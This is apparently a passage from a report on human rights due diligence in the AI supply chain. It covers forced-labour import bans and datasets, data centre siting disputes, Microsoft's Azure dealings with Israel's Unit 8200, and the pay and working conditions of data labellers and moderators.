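Import bans block tainted products that disclosure laws would let through as long as someone writes a report. Section 307 of the US Tariff Act of 1930 bars imports of goods made "wholly or in part" by forced labour. Customs officers normally need information that reasonably indicates forced labour before they can hold a type of goods, and the importer must then prove that its goods were made without it. In October 2019 they ordered a hold on gold from small mines in eastern Congo, but the order did not cover tantalum.

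The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022, removes the first stage for goods connected to Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the government has put Uyghurs and other minorities into forced labour programmes. Customs must presume that forced labour was involved if any part of a product comes from Xinjiang or from a company on a published list, however small the part is. The importer then has two ways out:

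- It can show by "clear and convincing evidence" that nobody did forced labour. This is almost impossible where independent investigators cannot work freely.
- It can show that nothing in the product came from Xinjiang or a listed company. Importers mostly try this, because it requires documents about suppliers and not proof of working conditions.

Human Rights Watch estimated in 2024 that Xinjiang produced about 9% of the world's aluminium, and the US government treats aluminium and copper as priority sectors for enforcement. If customs held a shipment of servers because of their aluminium heat sinks, the importer would have to trace the metal through each supplier back to the smelter, with invoices and production records that match the shipment; a list of audited suppliers would not be enough.

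This gives companies a much stronger reason to map their supply chains than Form SD does, because they can't earn anything from a server held in a customs warehouse. But the presumption covers only one region and the listed companies, so it doesn't help an indebted migrant worker in a Malaysian plant unless customs opens an ordinary case. It also doesn't necessarily help the workers in Xinjiang, because a manufacturer can send parts made without forced labor to the United States and sell the rest elsewhere.

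From 14 December 2027, EU Regulation 2024/3015 will ban products made with forced labour from sale in the EU and from export. The ban applies to companies of any size and to forced labour anywhere, including inside the EU. Its main weakness is that the European Commission or a national authority has to prove that forced labour took place, although it can rely on the available facts if a company refuses to cooperate.

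If only one replaceable part was made with forced labour, the company has to dispose of only that part. A server whose fan was made with forced labour could go back on sale with a new fan. If a ban would disrupt a supply chain of strategic or critical importance, which could well include chips, the authority can order the company to hold the product back instead of destroying it while the company removes the forced labour.

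### Why a dataset crosses the border freely

US customs can stop circuit boards made with forced labour from entering the country. But if a data vendor confiscated its workers' passports and made them label images for a developer in California, the images would arrive over the internet without passing through customs.

Even with a checkpoint, section 307 probably would not cover electronic transmissions. Its import ban applies to "goods, wares, articles, and merchandise", and the US tariff schedule does not treat telecommunications transmissions as goods. In 2015, a federal appeals court held in *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* that "articles" in another section of the same act means material things. The trade commission therefore could not block digital models of patients' teeth that workers in Pakistan had made and sent electronically to Texas. The case concerned patents,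 not forced labour, but a court would probably read the word the same way in section 307.

Mailing the dataset on a hard drive would bring a physical object to the border, but the ban would most naturally apply to the drive rather than the data. A developer could avoid that argument by downloading the files instead.

It is less certain whether the EU's ban on products made with forced labour covers datasets. Regulation 2024/3015 defines a product as any item that people can value in money and trade, and it does not expressly require the item to be physical. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice used nearly the same definition in *The Software Incubator v Computer Associates* to hold that downloaded software could be "goods" under a different law. A dataset that a vendor sells outright might therefore qualify. Labelling on commission looks more like a service, and the regulation's tools, such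 as customs checks and the disposal of stock, fit physical objects much better. No authority can test this before the ban takes effect in December 2027.

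## Cloud services and data centres

Larkfield, the invented chatbot company, rents all its computing power from one provider. That provider has to examine the harm its data centres may do to people living nearby, and the harm its customers may do to others with the computing they rent. The provider can find out most of the facts about a data centre, because it stands in one place and needs permits, but it can see little of what its customers do.

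### Before building a data centre

Data centres use around 20% of the metered electricity in Ireland and 25% in Virginia, according to *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence*. At that scale, one company's choice of site can affect whether other people get power. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) links a shortage of grid capacity in parts of London to delays in building homes. Marciniak argues that whoever allocates the power should do so openly and give reasons, but not that households should always come first. Ohio's regulator now makes large new data centres pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less, so that households don't pay for power lines that nobody needs.

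A provider should settle the following questions before it commits to a site.

| Issue | What to find out | Whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Water | The source, the volume needed on the hottest day, the state of the basin in a drought year | Households, farmers, the water utility |
| Power | Spare grid capacity, who pays for new lines, which power plants will run more | Grid operator, consumer groups, people near those plants |
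| Air | Fumes from turbines and backup generators, added to existing pollution | Neighbours, local doctors, the health authority |
| Noise | The level at the nearest bedroom at night, including the hum of the fans | Neighbours |
| Land | Who owns, uses or claims it, including by custom | Landholders, tenants, Indigenous peoples' own representatives |

Annual averages can hide peaks in water use. A data centre that uses a million litres of water on an average day might need three million in a heatwave, when everyone else needs more too. Larkfield's provider could therefore report modest yearly use and still leave 50,000 residents with weak tap pressure on summer evenings. Air cooling avoids most of this water use but needs more electricity, so the better choice depends on whether water or power is scarcer locally.

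If a cloud provider leases a data centre, the landlord may hold the permits. But the provider's servers create the demand, so the provider would struggle to argue that it is only linked to the harm.

### Cerrillos and Memphis

In 2020, Google obtained environmental approval for a data centre in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile. It planned to draw up to 169 litres of groundwater a second, or 14.6 million litres a day, roughly what 80,000 people use at home at 180 litres each. Central Chile had been in drought for a decade, and residents campaigned against the project.

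In February 2024, Chile's Second Environmental Court partly reversed the approval. Marciniak reports that the court required the assessment to consider how a drier future climate would affect the aquifer. That September, Google said it would restart the permit process with air cooling. The residents' objection changed the design, but only after four years and a lawsuit. Google had met the regulator's requirements in 2020, but those requirements did not cover the effect of a drier climate on the aquifer, which neighbours were already asking about.

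In 2024, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set up a very large data centre in an old factory in south-west Memphis, near mostly Black neighbourhoods that already lived with heavy industry. The local grid could not supply enough power at first, so xAI ran gas turbines on the site. In 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal campaign group, counted 35 turbines with a combined capacity of about 420 megawatts and no air pollution permits. The county health department considered that temporary turbines did not need permits. It held a public hearing in April 2025, months after the turbines had started, and approved 15 of them in July. The hearing came too late to affect the choice of site, though it could still affect the filters and the number of turbines.

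### Indigenous peoples' consent

Under the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007), states should consult Indigenous peoples, through the peoples' own representative institutions, to obtain their free and informed consent before approving a project that affects their land. The declaration is not binding, but the International Labour Organization's Convention 169 binds the states that have ratified it, including Chile, and requires them to consult with the aim of reaching agreement.

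Lawyers disagree about whether this amounts to a veto. A company can avoid much of that dispute by looking elsewhere after a refusal, which is easier for a data centre than for a mine because a mine has to be where the ore is. In practice, companies often choose the site before consulting. In January 2025, the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation in Alberta objected that nobody had consulted it about Wonder Valley, a planned 7.5-gigawatt data centre complex on its traditional territory. The investor Kevin O'Leary had announced the project and its location a month earlier.

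The choice of country also matters because it determines which government can demand the data. A dissident whose emails are stored there could be at risk even if they live far away. At Microsoft's 2025 annual meeting, shareholders proposed a report on siting data centres in "countries of significant human rights concern", partly because of the company's plans for Saudi Arabia. The proposal won 27.48% of the vote, according to PRI's *Report on Data Operations in Human Rights Hotspots at Microsoft Corporation*.

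### What a provider can know without reading customer data

Cloud companies know a good deal about their customers, even though they promise not to look at customers' files and often can't because the customer holds the encryption keys. They have the contract, sales correspondence, support requests, bills, the amount of storage used, and the names of the AI services in use. If a company opens an account as a marketing agency and then transcribes a million hours of phone calls, its provider can notice the mismatch without listening to the calls.

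| Stage | What the provider can check | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | Identity, owners, stated purpose, record of abuse | False purposes; resellers that hide the real user |
| Contract | Which unit will use the service and why; a right to ask questions and suspend service | Changes after signing |
| Size of use | Sudden growth, new services, a mismatch with the stated purpose | Small projects; software on the customer's own servers |
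| Complaint | Business records, staff interviews, the customer's answers, outside evidence | Data that the customer has already moved |

Most providers already run checks at sign-up, but largely for export control, sanctions and fraud, such as whether the customer is on a list, is in a restricted country or is using a stolen card. A human rights check assesses whether a legitimate customer might use the service to harm people. A friendly government's intelligence agency will easily pass the sign-up checks, but it should receive the closest attention in a human rights check.

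The OECD suggests building criteria for high-risk sales into existing export control procedures, which would save effort. But it wrote that advice for companies that develop or run AI systems. It tells suppliers of computing power to question high-risk AI developers directly, which doesn't cover customers that aren't developing AI, such as an army that stores phone calls. A company such as Microsoft, which rents out storage and also runs AI services, should follow both sets of advice.

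### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025, the Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency, stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. According to *‘A million calls an hour’*, AURDIP's repost of the investigation, the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, won the support of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for a customised and segregated area within Azure at a meeting in late 2021.

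*Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry into Israel's use* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that officers could use the system to collect, play back and analyse millions of calls a day. The 2025 investigation estimated that Microsoft's Dutch servers held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, enough for some 200 million hours of audio. Sources in the unit said the calls had helped to prepare airstrikes in Gaza.

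Microsoft replied that it had "no information" about the kind of data the unit planned to store, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Media response*. It has also said that Nadella and other senior executives did not know about the calls.

Microsoft had already carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm to gather facts after earlier press reports about the Israeli military's use of its technology. In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that interviews with dozens of employees and an assessment of documents had produced no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see what customers do with its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli defence ministry does on other companies' clouds.

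Microsoft began a second review on 15 August, led by the law firm Covington & Burling, and had results 41 days later. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025), Microsoft's president, told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He said that Microsoft had disabled specific storage and AI services for one unit. He also said that it had not opened any of the ministry's files and had used only its own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages.

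This makes it hard to blame customer privacy for the first review's failure, because Microsoft would have had many of the same business records in May. The main differences were that the Guardian had since made a precise allegation, naming a unit and a type of data, and that the first review had focused on whether the technology was helping to target people.

Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources "had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". That is true of the contents of the calls, but the warning signs were apparent without them. The customer was a spy agency that wanted a segregated area and stored an enormous amount of data. A check on the volume of use should have caught this well before 2025.

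Microsoft's own staff were another possible source of information. Davies and Abraham report that several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were reservists, and that the inquiry examined conflicting loyalties among employees in Tel Aviv. Some of them held Israeli security clearances. A head office that relies on such employees to describe a secret customer may learn only what the customer allows them to disclose.

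### The effect of the cut-off

The cut-off came too late to stop the surveillance. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, Unit 8200 appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's first report, and intelligence sources said that it planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Lawfare cites Israeli press reports in which military officials said they had backed up the data in advance and suffered no damage. The officials had reason to play down any loss, but the seven weeks between the report and the cut-off were enough time to copy the files.

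Microsoft's action still had some effect. The unit lost AI services as well as storage, and other customers learned that the company would enforce its terms against a government. JNS reported in 2026 that Israel's defence ministry was likely to seek renewal of key Microsoft contracts on a smaller scale and had moved some of its systems to Amazon and Google.

### Staff, investors and the June 2026 summary

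Employees had raised similar concerns since 2024, according to *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a filing by Investor Advocates for Social Justice, which coordinates religious and other investors. In August 2025, protesters set up a camp at Microsoft's headquarters and some occupied Smith's office. Microsoft fired four of the employees who took part in protests, citing serious breaches of its policies. A company can reasonably punish people for occupying an office, but the filing also cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft flagged internal emails containing words such as "Gaza". That could discourage employees from reporting the concerns that due diligence needs to hear about.

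Microsoft's *Additional Proxy Materials* (2025) announced Trusted Technology Review, a channel through which any employee can report a concern, openly or anonymously. A month later, shareholders rejected a proposal for a report on how well Microsoft's due diligence prevents customer misuse, though it won over 26% of the vote, GeekWire reported. ADL (2025), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, welcomed the defeat and said the proposal was aligned with the boycott movement against Israel. The proposal's request does not mention any country, but much of its supporting statement is about Israel.

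In May 2026, the digital rights group EFF joined Amnesty International and others in asking Microsoft to publish its findings. The head of Microsoft Israel left that month after an investigation into the subsidiary's defence work, and Microsoft put the subsidiary under its French office, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*.

On 4 June, the company released a five-page final report, Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. Covington's findings had not changed. Microsoft promised five improvements:

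- better reviews before it signs national security contracts
- closer oversight of employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States
- periodic reviews of its acceptable use policies as circumstances change, including in conflict areas
- more guidance for staff on what customers may do
- more ways for staff to raise concerns

The first two respond directly to what went wrong. The third could have the most effect, because the 2021 arrangement changed in nature after the war began in October 2023. But Microsoft set no deadlines for these reviews and did not commit to checking unusual growth in storage or AI use.

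Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Why Investors Re-Filed the HRDD Shareholder Proposal, Despite Microsoft’s Summary-of-Findings Report* (2026) objects that journalists, not Microsoft, detected the misuse, and that the company says nothing about its own responsibility or about remedy. Both points are fair. But the investors overstate the case when they write that the summary confirms that mass surveillance recordings were stored. Microsoft says only that evidence supported "elements" of the reporting, and since nobody opened the files, the review could not prove what was in them. Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use was permitted, but does not report receiving any such proof.

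Microsoft has not addressed remedy, and it has not said whether it contributed to the harm or was only directly linked to it. If it sold ordinary storage to a customer who misused it, it was only linked and owes no compensation. If it built a special area for a surveillance agency and should have known what would be stored there, it probably contributed. The Guardian's account suggests that it contributed, while Microsoft calls its dealings with the ministry "a standard commercial relationship". Microsoft has not published the sales and engineering records that would help to decide this.

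The investors filed the proposal again, backed by holdings of more than $300 million, up from $80 million. The proposal also cites reports that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses Microsoft's cloud in its deportation campaign (IPJC, 2026). Microsoft says it does not believe the agency uses its cloud for mass surveillance. Investor Advocates for Social Justice counts at least 635 active Microsoft subscriptions with the Israeli military, so the 2025 cut-off left most of the relationship in place. Protest organisers were still calling for a complete break in August 2026 (KIRO 7, *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties*, 2026). Shareholders are due to vote on the proposal on 8 December 2026.

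### How Google and Amazon have answered

Google and Amazon have disclosed much less. Both supply the Israeli government under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract from 2021. Google fired about 50 employees after protests against the contract in April 2024, and has said that the contract is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work. Amazon did not reply when the Guardian asked about the planned transfer of Unit 8200's data.

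In October 2025, the Guardian and its partners reported that the Nimbus contract bars Google and Amazon from restricting Israel's access to their cloud services, even if its use breaches their terms of service. Both companies denied evading their legal obligations. If the report is right, they gave up their main leverage when they signed, and a later review could do little more than record the harm. This is a strong reason to do human rights checks before signing a contract.

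In another case, Amazon shut down the accounts of NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells spyware to governments, after Amnesty International showed in 2021 that NSO was using Amazon's services to deliver the spyware. NSO was a private company and a small customer, so Amazon risked much less by acting against it than it would by confronting a defence ministry.

### The case against policing lawful customers

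Many people in the industry think courts and governments, rather than cloud providers, should judge how customers use cloud services. Unlike an elected government, a cloud company answers to shareholders rather than voters, and it knows little about a foreign war. A provider that inspected its customers' work would also threaten the privacy of hospitals, newspapers and opposition parties. Customers need to know that a provider will not cut them off because of bad publicity. European governments already worry about losing service. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him, though Microsoft said it had not cut off the court. A government that loses one provider can also move to another, as Israel's Unit 8200 apparently planned to do.

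Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company's responsibility does not depend on whether a state meets its own obligations. The commentary to Principle 13 counts any "non-State or State entity" directly linked to a company's products or services among its business relationships, so these can include a defence ministry. Under Principle 23, companies should treat the risk of causing or contributing to gross abuses as a legal compliance issue wherever they operate. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* adds that conflict areas call for heightened due diligence, and that a company should not confuse respecting human rights with managing its reputation.

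The objection is a sound argument against reading customers' files, which the Guiding Principles do not require. It is a much weaker argument against asking a spy agency why it wants a segregated cloud, or declining to build one. A provider can also make its decisions more predictable by publishing its rules, warning customers before it acts (unless people are in immediate danger) and allowing appeals. Customers may still move to another provider, which is a reason for providers to adopt common standards. That risk does not excuse a provider for failing to act, just as a smelter could not defend buying conflict coltan by pointing out that its competitors would.

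### The law on customer checks

No general law in the United States or the EU requires compute providers to check whether customers will use their services to violate human rights. The CSDDD leaves out what customers do with a service. Several narrower laws apply:

- **US sanctions** forbid American providers to serve people and organisations on government lists, whatever they use the service for.
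- **US export controls** mainly cover the shipment of chips, not the rental of their processing power. In May 2025, the Commerce Department warned providers that they may need a licence if they know that a customer based in China, or in certain other countries, will train AI models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access.
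- **A proposed US identity rule** from January 2024 would make providers verify foreign customers and report those who train very large models. The Commerce Department had not finalised it by the end of 2025. Its purpose is national security.
- **The EU's dual-use regulation** (2021/821) does mention human rights. If an exporter's own due diligence shows that surveillance technology is intended for internal repression or serious human rights violations, it must tell the authorities. But this covers only items specially designed for covert surveillance, so ordinary cloud storage probably falls outside it.
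- **The EU's Digital Services Act** prohibits governments from imposing a general duty on hosting companies, including cloud providers, to monitor what they store. A host can lose its protection from liability if it knows about illegal content and does not act quickly.

EU data protection law may reach further, because it places duties on companies that process personal data for others. In December 2025, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties filed a complaint about Microsoft with Ireland's data protection regulator over the Palestinian data. The regulator would have to decide how far those duties extend when the customer is a foreign military and the provider says it did not know what it was storing.

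## What is known about data workers' conditions

Data workers are harder to locate than data centres. The people who prepare Larkfield's data may work from home in several countries, under contracts that forbid them to discuss their work. Most of what outsiders know about these workers comes from unions, campaigners, academics and journalists who have persuaded some of them to talk. A company can use this evidence to decide which harms to look for, but the evidence is too patchy to establish how common those harms are.

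### The work in 2026

At least four kinds of data work can go into a product such as the benefits chatbot:

- Labellers attach information to raw material, for instance by marking whether a claimant's message concerns housing or disability. Others transcribe speech or draw outlines around objects in images.
- Raters score or compare a model's answers, and the developer uses their scores to train the model further.
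- Experts write examples for the model to learn from. A benefits lawyer might write a hard question, a correct answer and a checklist for grading other answers.
- Moderators review what people post on a platform or type into a chatbot, and remove or flag threats, abuse and other harmful content.

Content moderation and data labelling overlap. Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026) surveyed 81 current and former data workers for *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*. Of these, 78 had been moderators, 18 of whom had also labelled data. Social media companies also use moderators' decisions to train automatic filters. Some contracts call moderators "customer service representatives", so a company that asks its suppliers only about data labelling will miss some of them.

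People also keep checking a model's answers after its release, as its users and their questions change. Developers train models partly on data that other models generate, but GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026) argues that people still have to check and correct such data. The Aapti Institute, an Indian research group, wrote the report for GIZ, the German government's development agency.

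### Three ways of hiring data workers

| Who hires | Examples | Usual terms |
|---|---|---|
| Outsourcing firms | Sama, CloudFactory, Teleperformance | Short contracts, office shifts, supervisors, daily targets |
| Task platforms | Amazon Mechanical Turk, Appen, Microworkers | Contractor status, pay per task, no guaranteed work |
| Agencies for specialists | Mercor | Contractor status, hourly pay, work that stops when the project does |

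Many companies mix these forms, and GIZ distinguishes six. Microsoft runs an internal platform where its staff post small tasks for workers recruited by outside vendors. Uber has offered its American drivers paid tasks such as recording their voices, and in September 2025 it began a similar trial in 12 Indian cities.

Most of the lower-paid work goes to countries such as India, the Philippines, Kenya and Venezuela. According to GIZ, most data workers are between 20 and 35, and many have degrees but cannot find suitable jobs at home. The age estimate relies on research from 2017, before demand for professionals grew.

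That demand has drawn in American doctors, lawyers and programmers. Mercor said in October 2025 that it had more than 30,000 experts, who earned over $85 an hour on average, and that it paid out more than $1.5 million a day. By those figures, the average expert works about half an hour a day, which may suit a doctor who wants extra income but is too little to live on. The work can also disappear quickly. In November 2025, press reports said that Mercor had ended a project for Meta with more than 5,000 contractors and offered them similar work at $16 an hour instead of $21.

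### How researchers reach the workers

The African questionnaire has the most detailed figures on outsourcing firms. Academics, the data rights organisation PersonalData.IO and the African Content Moderators Union designed it together, and the union sent it to its contacts. The union's involvement made the questions realistic and probably encouraged people who feared reprisals to answer.

The sample was narrow. Of the 68 people who named an employer, 48 had worked for Sama, an outsourcing firm headquartered in San Francisco. Of the 66 who gave a location, 62 lived in Kenya. Of all 81 respondents, 67 were unemployed when they answered. The results therefore mainly describe what happened to former Sama moderators in Kenya, and Pidoux and colleagues do not claim that their results are representative.

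For its report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Communications Workers of America, a union, worked with the campaign group TechEquity to survey 160 data workers in the United States and interview 15. The survey's percentages may be too high, because both organisations want to change the industry and people with a complaint are more likely to fill in a union's survey. But wages and paid hours are harder to exaggerate than a general opinion of one's employer.

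*Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), by the labour rights group Equidem, draws on interviews with 113 workers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. Interviews like these show how targets and penalties work, but not what share of the workforce faces them.

GIZ and the Aapti Institute held three regional consultations, on Africa, Southeast Asia and South Asia, and interviewed experts. The participants came from labour groups, research, journalism and policy, so the reports are useful for understanding how the industry operates and what each region wants from governments. Most of their figures on pay and targets come from earlier work, including Equidem's, so a company that cites both GIZ and Equidem on bonus cuts is citing the same evidence twice.

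In the Data Workers' Inquiry, led by the sociologist Milagros Miceli, data workers investigate their own workplaces and publish what they find. They know the work and can talk to colleagues who would not talk to a stranger. But the participants are not a representative sample, and many of them took part because they wanted conditions to change.

The sociologist Julian Posada interviewed 38 Latin American platform workers and described how families and neighbours contribute to the work, for instance by sharing a computer or taking over tasks. A platform that counts accounts would miss these people, and so would a buyer that asks about the health of its labellers. The interviews took place in a region with severe economic problems, especially in Venezuela, so they provide little evidence about people who rate AI answers in Ohio.

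These studies concentrate on workers and their direct employers. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026), SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinationals, places responsibility on the technology companies that buy the work. This fits GIZ's account, in which the buyers set the contract terms, quality standards and price. It also matters for due diligence, because a buyer that sets harmful terms may be contributing to the harm.

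### Pay and unpaid time

Of the 58 people who answered the salary question in the African questionnaire, 47 (81%) earned $500 a month or less, including 34 who earned between $251 and $500. Pidoux and colleagues give 42 instead of 47, apparently because they left out the five who earned less than $100. At 176 hours a month, $251 to $500 is $1.43 to $2.84 an hour, which agrees with press reports of about $2.

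Pidoux and colleagues compare these salaries with Kenya's average of $590 a month. The average is a weak benchmark because a few high earners can raise it, and many Kenyans in other jobs also earn less than $590. A comparison with the cost of living in Nairobi would better show whether the pay is adequate.

The American workers reported a median wage of $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year if they work every week. A quarter relied on public assistance. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for this time. A worker with the median wage and paid hours who also waits eight unpaid hours a week earns less than $12 for each hour at the computer, so a buyer needs to calculate effective pay and not just ask for the hourly rate.

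The pay gap between countries is large even for similar work. GIZ cites press reports that American contractors earned about $15 an hour for work on ChatGPT while Kenyans earned less than $2. Prices in Kenya are lower, but even if a dollar buys three times as much there, $2 an hour is equivalent to only about $6 in the United States.

### Short contracts, targets and monitoring

Among the 63 African respondents who described their contracts, 15 had contracts of less than three months and seven had no contract at all. Of the 55 who answered a question about renewal, 20 had renewed their contracts at least three times. Almost all the shortest contracts were at Sama. A firm that renews contracts every few months rarely needs to dismiss anyone because it can let a contract expire. GIZ also reports that Kenyan firms timed contracts to end before workers qualified for the benefits of regular employment.

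Of 62 respondents, 38 said they worked more than eight hours a day. Contracts were for more than eight hours for 27 of 61 respondents, so much of this overwork was contractual. An auditor who only compared timesheets with contracts would miss the contracted overwork.

Moderators may have only seconds for each item, with hundreds or thousands in the queue. GIZ, citing Equidem, describes workplaces with cameras, software that flags pauses, and accuracy targets of 98% or 99%. Workers who miss their targets can lose bonuses that make up 50% to 70% of their total pay. In the Philippines, some firms penalise a whole team when one member falls short, so colleagues end up supervising one another.

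In the United States, 87% of surveyed workers said they regularly received tasks they did not have enough training for. More than half of those with a time estimate for each task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. Developers also have their own reason to care about these complaints, since rushed ratings make worse training data.

### Psychological harm

The best evidence of psychological harm concerns moderators. In the African questionnaire, 54 of 63 respondents reported high emotional stress and 47 reported a lack of psychological support. Respondents picked out problems they had faced, so their answers don't measure how ill they were or for how long. GIZ lists symptoms such as insomnia, anxiety, depression and signs of post-traumatic stress.

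Miceli goes further in a Guardian article that Stephens (2026) reposts in *'In the end, you feel blank'*. She compares moderation to work in "any lethal industry" and says she has yet to see evidence that any moderators escape harm. Her research gives her reason to worry, but it attracts people who have suffered, so it is a poor way to find those who have not. A 2024 survey of 213 moderators by Ruth Spence and colleagues gives a more moderate picture. More than a quarter showed moderate to severe psychological distress, and distress was worse among those who saw disturbing content more often.

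That is still a very high rate for an office job, and the link with exposure suggests that limiting exposure would help. Yet when the Guardian spoke to eight Indian companies that label or moderate content, only two said they provided psychological support. In the American survey, 23% of workers had health insurance through their employer.

Much less is known about people who do other kinds of data work. A labeller who outlines cars all day probably suffers more from eye strain, boredom and anxiety about income than from trauma. But raters and people who test a model's safety may also have to read or write violent and sexual material. Buyers should therefore ask what material workers handle rather than rely on job titles.

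### Secrecy and reprisals

Vendors have a legitimate reason for confidentiality agreements, because workers handle private messages and unreleased products, but workers often understand the agreements to cover working conditions too. In a netzpolitik.org interview about the *Data Workers' Inquiry*, Miceli says that some workers did not seek psychological or legal advice because someone had told them it would breach the agreement. Among the African respondents, 42 of 63 named strict confidentiality agreements as a problem, and 52 feared reprisals for speaking up.

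Reprisals against data workers are hard to prove. The five union organisers who helped write the African study all say they lost their jobs because of their activism. Two of them left shortly before their contracts would have expired, when Sama's moderation project moved to another firm, Majorel. A transfer like this could hide retaliation, but it could also be an ordinary change of supplier that ended everyone's job. Several of the union's spokespeople say firms have blacklisted them, and the union has not managed to register with the Kenyan authorities.

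Similar disputes have arisen in the United States. In September 2025, Wired reported that GlobalLogic, which supplies raters to Google, had laid off more than 200 of them during a dispute over pay and conditions. Some of the workers called the layoffs retaliation. Google replied that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, as the employers, were responsible for working conditions, and that Google audits its suppliers. This may be correct under employment law, but Google may still be responsible under the UN Guiding Principles.

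### What workers value and what vendors answer

Many data workers want better conditions rather than an end to the work. Pidoux and colleagues, who are critical of the industry, say that the union's members object to their working conditions, not to the work itself. The Communications Workers of America found that American workers valued the work's flexibility and accessibility, which can matter a great deal to people who are disabled or care for a child. GIZ adds that platforms give workers access to foreign currency and that more skilled platform work brings somewhat higher and steadier pay.

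The strongest evidence that data work can help people comes from a randomised trial in Nairobi. MIT researchers found that people to whom Sama offered training and a job referral later earned more on average than a control group. Unlike a survey of former employees, a trial like this can show that a job is better than the alternatives. But it measured employment and income, and did not test whether moderating violent content makes people ill.

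Vendors dispute some accounts of pay and workload. In 2023, Time magazine reported that Sama's workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling toxic text for OpenAI, and that three of them said they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama said the number was 70 and that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax. The company's records of pay and completed tasks could settle the dispute, but Sama has not published them.

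Fairwork, a research project that rates working conditions, described "a broader culture of fear" at Sama but acknowledged that the company's managers had engaged with its findings and promised improvements. Equidem has published replies from Meta, OpenAI and Scale AI alongside its report. Such replies are worth reading, but a promise to improve is not evidence that anything has changed.

### What the evidence cannot show

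Nobody has a reliable count of data workers. LiveLaw's *How India's Labour Laws Fail To Protect Workers Behind AI Content Moderation* cites an estimate of 70,000 in India in 2021, which is old for such a fast-growing industry. The African study lists more than three million employees for one firm, Africashore, which is more than Walmart employs. The study's figure of 410,000 for Teleperformance Nigeria appears to be the whole group's worldwide headcount. Neither figure is reliable enough to use in estimating the number of data workers in Africa.

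Client names are often secret too. Pidoux and colleagues found information on clients for only seven of the 17 firms they mapped. A worker may not know whose model she is training, so even an accurate account of her conditions may not help a developer discover that it is involved.

The samples have opposite biases that do not necessarily cancel out. Unions reach many people who have left or lost their jobs. Surveys on task platforms miss people whom the platform has removed. Current employees may also give milder answers because they fear being identified.

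Workers can sometimes obtain better evidence themselves. GIZ's *Fragmented Responsibility* (2026) describes a project in which PersonalData.IO and the moderators' union use data protection law to request the records that Sama, TELUS International and Teleperformance hold on their workers, such as task accuracy and screen time. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 gives people a right of access, although GIZ writes that only the EU's data protection law provides for these requests. The method could therefore work in Kenya, where much of the harm occurs, if the authorities there enforce the act.

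### Why labour law misses many of these workers

Employment law usually protects employees, but most platforms classify their workers as independent contractors, who in many countries have no right to a minimum wage, sick pay or paid leave. Participants in the South Asian consultation saw this as the region's main problem, because workers without legal recognition can't easily use any other protection.

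Employees of outsourcing firms have an employer in their own country, but that employer may have little control over the price or deadline. At the African consultation, participants said that layers of subcontracting made it hard for workers to find out who was responsible for their wages or mental health care. Courts can look past those layers, and some Kenyan judges have been willing to hear claims against Meta. However, a 2024 Kenyan business bill, which GIZ describes as already law, would protect technology companies from liability for their subcontractors' working conditions.

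Cross-border hiring can also make it harder for data workers to enforce their rights. If a platform in California engages a labeller in Manila under terms that choose Californian law and private arbitration, a Philippine labour inspector has no office to visit. The labeller might never bring even a good claim, because she would have to pursue an American company over a few hundred dollars.

Due diligence laws could help by placing duties on the buyer. Unions could use the CSDDD, for example, to put pressure on European customers, but GIZ found little awareness of the directive in any of the three regions.

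### The EU Platform Work Directive

The EU and the International Labour Organization have both adopted new rules for platform workers, including people who do small tasks online. As of December 2026, neither set of rules protects many data workers.

| | EU Platform Work Directive | ILO Convention 193 |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Work done in the EU | Countries that ratify it |
| Employment status | National law must presume employment if the platform controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise | The facts decide, not the contract's label |
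| Automated decisions | Workers can ask a human to review important decisions | Workers can get written explanations and human review |
| Position in December 2026 | Four of 27 member states met the deadline | Adopted in June 2026, not yet in force |

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that all the others missed it. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) lists the four as Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) notes that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft by 1 December.

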